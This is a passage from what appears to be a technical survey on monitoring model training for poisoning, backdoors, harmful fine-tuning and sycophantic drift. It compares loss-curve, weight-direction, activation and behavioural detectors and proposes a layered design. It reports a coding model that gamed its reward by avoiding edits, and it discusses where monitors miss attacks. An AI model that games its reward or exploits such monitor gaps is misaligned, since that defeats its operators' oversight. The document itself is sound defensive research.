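In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made to users' code. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often sensible, but nothing in the reward limited it, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and corrected the reward. The training reward could not have revealed the problem, because the model could protect its reward by avoiding edits, so an operator has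 to track the behaviour separately.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users judge the results, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is easier to meet for code than for personal advice. Cursor can check whether an edit stays in the codebase, and in one A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed 2.28% more often with the retrained model. But someone who asks whether to quit a job may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up long before learning whether it was good advice.

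Before each release, Cursor also runs the new checkpoint through a set of evaluations to check that it is not significantly worse than the previous one. A slow decline could pass a comparison between neighbouring checkpoints unless Cursor also compares each one with a fixed reference.

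## Comparing the cases and combining the signals

Including the GPT-4o update, the eight cases range from damage within a single training step to damage that built up over weeks.

| Case | Source of corruption | Speed | Signal that moved | Signal that did not | What revealed the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375-billion-parameter pre-training | Instability, no known attack | A few steps | Loss; gradient norm in the last ten steps | Earlier gradient norms | Loss thresholds |
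| Faulty processors | Wrong arithmetic | One step, or many small errors | Distance from a twin's weights; sometimes the gradient norm | Usually the loss | Repeated computation |
| Poisoned linear classifier | Examples chosen to pass a filter | Tens to thousands of examples | Direction of the weights | Input length; rejection rate | Errors on clean examples |
| Adapting image classifier | Its own wrong guesses | Tens to thousands of batches | Entropy, which fell; spread of predictions | Gradient norm after a brief jump | Labelled test pictures |
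| Network anomaly detector | Slowly growing extra traffic | Weeks | Traffic volume; main directions of variation | Rejection rate | Simulated floods |
| Continual image learning | Blurred pictures | One task | Average activations | Validation accuracy | Clean test pictures |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Bad advice or insecure code | Tens to hundreds of steps | Activations; weight change by layer | Loss and total weight change were poor guides | Answers to harmless questions |
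| GPT-4o update | Feedback that favoured flattery | One release | User ratings, which improved | Offline evaluations; OpenAI published no loss or gradient curves | Behaviour in use |

Alarms on the loss and the gradient norm respond to the size of a disturbance. That was enough to detect loss spikes and the worst hardware errors, but an attacker could reverse the linear classifier using examples of ordinary length unless a filter also restricted their direction. In the network detector, each week's change was small, but the changes did damage because they kept going in the same direction.

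Corruption is harder to detect during fine-tuning and learning from user feedback, because useful learning also moves the weights steadily in one direction. To tell useful learning from harmful learning, an operator must check what the model has learned, using activations linked to known traits or the model's answers.

### Loss curves of individual examples

Recording each example's loss separately avoids the dilution in a batch average. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, use these records to find backdoors in image datasets. Some earlier defences assumed that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, while others assumed that they learn them more slowly. Alex and colleagues found both patterns. In one attack, the poisoned images had a higher loss than clean ones until the tenth epoch (pass through the data) and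 a lower loss afterwards.

Their method, BaDLoss, works as follows:

1. Include 250 examples known to be clean in the training set, and train for 30% of the usual number of epochs.
2. Record every example's loss at each epoch, which gives a loss curve.
3. Measure how far each curve lies from the 50 nearest clean curves.
4. Discard the 40% of examples with the most unusual curves, and train a new model on the rest.

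For example, suppose a clean picture has losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 over three epochs, and a poisoned one has losses of 2.5, 1.0 and 0. Their average losses are the same, but the distance between the curves is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71.

Alex and colleagues planted several backdoors at once, which together affected about 8% of the pictures in CIFAR-10. With BaDLoss, triggers worked 8.0% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for the other defences. On the much larger ImageNet, BaDLoss reduced the rate from 88.6% to 15.6%.

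The method discards a lot of clean data. If the rejected 40% contains all the poison and the poison makes up 8% of the data, the method also rejects about a third of the clean examples. In tests with one attack at a time, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. On traffic signs, single attacks still succeeded 32.7% of the time, compared with 9.7% for an older method that searches the trained model for triggers.

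BaDLoss also works less well on small datasets, and it may reject examples from rare classes because their loss curves are less stable. Several simultaneous attacks can cause loss spikes that make all the curves noisy, so the method excludes epochs with an unusually high average loss. An attacker could choose the amount of poison so that the poisoned examples' curves resemble clean ones.

BaDLoss needed 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, but a model that sees each example once produces only one loss per example, which is not enough to form a curve. An operator could store a sample of past examples and recompute their losses at later checkpoints without training on them again. The resulting curves might reveal a group of examples whose loss falls unusually fast, but only after the model has trained on them. Alex and colleagues did not test this variant.

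### Directions of weight change

The total length of a weight change hides how the change is distributed. Singular value decomposition describes the change ΔW in one weight matrix as a sum of simpler changes:

ΔW = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to inputs along a direction v and changes the output along a direction u, with strength σ. The length of ΔW is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). A change with one term of strength 5 has the same length as a change with 25 terms of strength 1, although the first acts along a single direction.

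Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtracted a base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and found that the strongest directions in the difference often correspond to behaviour acquired in fine-tuning. Their monitor takes the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices per layer. While the model is in use, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It records the lowest and highest similarities in normal traffic and flags an input whose similarity falls outside that range.

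If normal inputs arrive in random order, the newest of n inputs has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The measured rates in the backdoor tests were all below 1%.

The monitor caught at least 93% of answers to triggered prompts in eight of nine backdoor set-ups. In the ninth it caught 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the normal traffic. The direction of the activations was often much more informative than the size of their change. On one poisoned model, a monitor based on size caught 11.5% of triggered prompts, while the directional monitor caught them all.

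This method finds a backdoor only when someone uses its trigger. After an alarm, it also widens the normal range to include the new value, so later uses of the same trigger may not raise an alarm. An operator could prevent that by keeping the range fixed until someone has reviewed the input.

A small change may not be among the strongest directions. Zhong and Raghunathan found no political direction in the weights of OLMo, an open language model, although political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the fine-tuning data they sampled. If the operator of an online learner always subtracted the same starting checkpoint, small, consistent changes would accumulate until they stood out. To find out what a direction does, the operator could read the conversations that activate it most strongly, as Zhong and Raghunathan did with the help of another language model.

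The same decomposition can help identify individual poisoned training examples. *GradSentry* (2026) computes the gradient of each fine-tuning example and measures how evenly its singular values are spread. They were more evenly spread for poisoned examples than for clean ones. This method uses the structure of a gradient instead of its length. However, computing a separate gradient for each example takes a lot of memory, and the experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning.

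### Shifts in internal activations

Weight changes affect behaviour through the model's activations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in the activations linked to traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for responses that show the trait and the average for responses that do not.

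If d is that vector scaled to length 1, the drift of a later checkpoint is

drift = (h_now − h_start)·d

where each h is the model's average activation on the same prompts. With d = (1, 0), a shift of (3, 4) gives a drift of 3, while a shift of (0, 5) gives no drift, although both shifts have length 5.

Nghiem and colleagues built their activation monitor from seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and measured drift on 115 neutral prompts at each checkpoint. It missed about 2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged about 2% of safe ones. A monitor built from a single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7% and flagged 25.5%. One that used the length of the activation shift missed 24.0% and flagged 2.0%. The choice of traits also mattered, since a monitor built from seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

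The seven-trait monitor rarely gave advance warning. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, its alarm came at the same checkpoint as the change in answers in 16, earlier in four and later in four. The monitor's advantage is that reading activations takes less computation than generating and grading answers.

The monitor also depends on labelled examples of harmful training. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the three harmful-advice datasets from an expanded calibration set, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68.0%. One version of the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter model until they recalibrated it. It also failed on models already misaligned at the start, so a corrupted reference can make the method useless.

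*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) avoids labelled traits by comparing a new model with a trusted base model on 10 to 30 prompts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, filters out features related to writing style. The score is the squared length of the remaining difference. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, this score separated harmful from clean fine-tuning even when only 1% of the training examples were bad, while harm in the generated answers became detectable only at 7.5%.

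That gap may arise partly because the answers were tested on only 30 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time has a 55% chance of giving none in 30 attempts. The activation score was also less reliable on one of the four models and with small low-rank adapters. In these cases, a contaminated model scored higher than a clean one only about 82–86% of the time.

### Testing answers against a fixed reference

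Testing a model's answers does not require access to its activations, but it takes more compute, and repeated tests produce false alarms. At a 5% false alarm rate, a system that tests a new checkpoint every five hours would average 1.7 false alarms a week.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test that an operator can check after every batch of prompts without increasing this risk. It sends the same prompts to a baseline model and the current model, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small network φ learns from earlier scores how the two models differ. The evidence W starts at 1, and each new prompt multiplies it by

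(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b and b′ are the two models' scores and ε is the amount of change that the operator tolerates. If the behaviour has changed by no more than ε, W does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. If each prompt multiplied W by 1.03, it would reach 20 after about 100 prompts.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and compared ten damaged checkpoints of each with the original. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least changed checkpoints almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, and it needed fewer answers to detect larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5%. The guaranteed 5% limit on false alarms covers only one comparison with the baseline, so starting a new test for every checkpoint adds a 5% risk each time.

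For a test with a fixed number of prompts, the operator can work out the necessary size in advance. Detecting a rise in bad answers from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of success, takes about this many prompts for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 prompts, and detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800. If the operator has already tested the fixed reference enough to know its rate almost exactly, detecting the rise to 4% in a new checkpoint takes only 480 prompts.

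Testing more behaviours requires a stricter threshold. Seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among them increases the number of prompts needed per behaviour from 1,140 to about 1,800.

These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used six paraphrases of each question but counted them as one unit because their answers were related. With 30 questions about whether a model seeks unnecessary resources, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points when about 95% of answers were good, and 6.5–11 points for models with more varied answers. For a test of 35 harmful requests, it was 11–23 points, so finding no significant change on that test would be only weak evidence that the model hadn't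 changed.

Records of where training data came from can make alarms and test results easier to interpret. Suppose one provider supplies 1% of the examples, and the loss on them rises by 0.5. The overall loss rises by only 0.005, but an operator who records the loss by provider would see the full rise. If a release test later fails, the records show which data to remove before training again. They do not prove that the data is sound, since a trusted provider may unknowingly pass on poisoned data.

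### Experiments with several signals

Internal signals and behavioural tests can disagree about the same model. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers. The model can answer directly or reason first. The table shows how much less often the model declined unnecessary resources or influence than a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the data | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
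|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

The activations moved steadily as the harmful share rose, while the answers with reasoning showed little of the change. An operator should therefore test a reasoning model both with and without reasoning. Damage can also be missed in an overall score. In a preliminary run with seven types of behaviour, the average did not move, although two types shifted clearly.

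Other combined tests cover systems whose weights do not change. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares a language-model judge with a monitor that uses data about each step, such as response times and tool results. The judge caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context. The monitor caught every corrupted-context case but did poorly on goal drift.

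*DriftGuard* (2026) applies five monitors to a system that moderates toxic comments, each comparing new comments with a reference batch. One monitor looks for changes in the text as a whole, while others estimate the model's uncertainty or the risk that it misses toxic comments. The general text monitor cannot determine whether a change affects safety, so the system also needs the more specific ones.

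*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) tracks gradual shifts in how agents use tools, context and delegation over about 300 steps. A detector with a fixed reference found the change in delegation by step 130 and the changes in tool use and context by about step 257. A detector without a fixed reference adapted to the changes in tool use and context, and could not observe one aspect of delegation.

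None of these experiments slowly poisoned a language model's weights and tested whether a combination of signals detected the poisoning. Kaplan came closest for language models, but varied the amount of harmful data between runs instead of introducing it gradually in one run. How well the signals work together against slow semantic manipulation is still unknown.

### Either alarm or both

An operator with two alarms must decide whether one is enough to trigger a response. Suppose that each has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and that their false alarms are independent. Over 100,000 updates, a system that responds to either alarm has about 200 false alarms. If both must go off at the same update, it has

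100,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.1

Requiring both alarms also makes the system miss any corruption that changes only one signal. If the alarms independently catch 80% and 60% of attacks, accepting either catches 92%, while requiring both catches 48%. Requiring both can even miss an attack that changes both signals, if it changes them at different times. Allowing the alarms to be up to 50 updates apart, in either order, makes such misses less likely but raises the number of false alarms from 0.1 to about 10.

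*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that retrains only when every drift detector detects drift. In a test on one real software update, this took about ten minutes. A software update may affect many signals at once, so the result is weak evidence of how the rule would handle a poisoning attack that changes only one.

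Many training signals are not independent. The loss and the gradient norm often rise together, so one noisy batch can trigger both alarms. If each alarm fires falsely on 0.1% of updates and the two are independent, requiring both leaves 0.1 false alarms in 100,000 updates. If the second alarm instead fires in 30% of the first one's false alarms, requiring both leaves 30. An operator can measure this overlap in healthy runs. A loss alarm and a test of factual answers probably overlap less than a loss alarm and a gradient alarm.

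### A layered design

The design below combines methods from separate experiments, none of which tested it as a whole. Lightweight checks run often and trigger lightweight responses, while slower tests determine whether to release or restore a model.

| Layer | Measurements | Reference | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | Loss, unclipped gradient norm, size of the proposed weight change | Fixed limits and recent values | Discard and repeat the update; quarantine the batch if the alarm recurs |
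| Many updates | Cumulative loss by data source, direction of weight change, activation drift | Fixed checkpoint and prompts | Pause releases and inspect the data |
| Before release | Facts, flattery, harmful requests and ordinary questions | Original model and last release | Block the release |

In the first layer, either alarm can be enough reason to repeat an update, because repeating it takes little compute. If the operator follows up each of the 200 false alarms with an independent test that has a 5% false alarm rate, about 10 remain. Updates that pass can still be harmful, so the later layers must run even when the first has raised no alarm.

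The cumulative checks, such as a cumulative-sum test of the loss, test whether a change persists and need a fixed reference. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) likewise recommends comparing inputs with a trusted "golden" baseline. For data whose order matters, such as sensor readings, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds a check on the average size of the step between successive values. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 2, 3 have the same mean and variance, but their average step sizes are 1 and 2.

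Release tests should run often enough that there is a useful earlier checkpoint to return to. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their insecure-code models every five steps. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, they could avoid the misalignment by choosing an earlier checkpoint that kept at least 90% of the task performance. Testing only the final model would have revealed the misalignment, but not where to stop training.

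The operator also needs to test answers outside the training task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no clear way to improve broad alignment without a higher training loss. They could, however, use activations from before fine-tuning to predict which test questions would later show the most misalignment. An operator might use such predictions to choose more sensitive questions, but the test would then be less representative of ordinary use.

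The release tests will probably need the most compute. Testing seven behaviours with 1,140 prompts each, both with and without reasoning, takes about 16,000 answers per checkpoint. With a new checkpoint every five hours, that is over half a million answers a week. The operator can reduce this by testing the fixed reference thoroughly once, or by running the full set less often and using activation drift to trigger extra tests. If the operator skipped the full tests whenever the activations looked normal, the system would depend on a monitor that works poorly outside its calibration data.

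Test sets also become less reliable over time, because the correct answers to some questions change and the prompts may end up in the training data. The operator can keep some questions fixed and replace others regularly, testing both the original model and the current one on the new questions. If the judge changes, the new judge should rescore the stored answers from both models. Otherwise, a change in the judge could look like a change in the model. A model may also recognise a test and answer differently, even if the questions are new. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results, but could not rule it out.

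When an alarm suggests corruption, the operator should quarantine recent data and stop releasing new checkpoints while investigating. Restoring an older model does not remove the bad examples from the data store, so training on the same stream could repeat the damage. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* prevents cycles of retraining and rollback by imposing a waiting period after each rollback. The system may end the wait early to respond to genuine drift if it rolled back only because the new model performed badly, but never if the cause was corrupted data.

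The operator must also keep checkpoints from before the damage began. If a cumulative alarm may take 10,000 updates to go off, keeping checkpoints from only the last 5,000 is not enough. Keeping frequent recent checkpoints, less frequent older ones and the original reference allows a short rollback after a hardware fault and a long one after slow poisoning. The operator should run the release tests on the restored checkpoint before resuming, because the estimated start of a gradual change is usually too late and the checkpoint may already be damaged.
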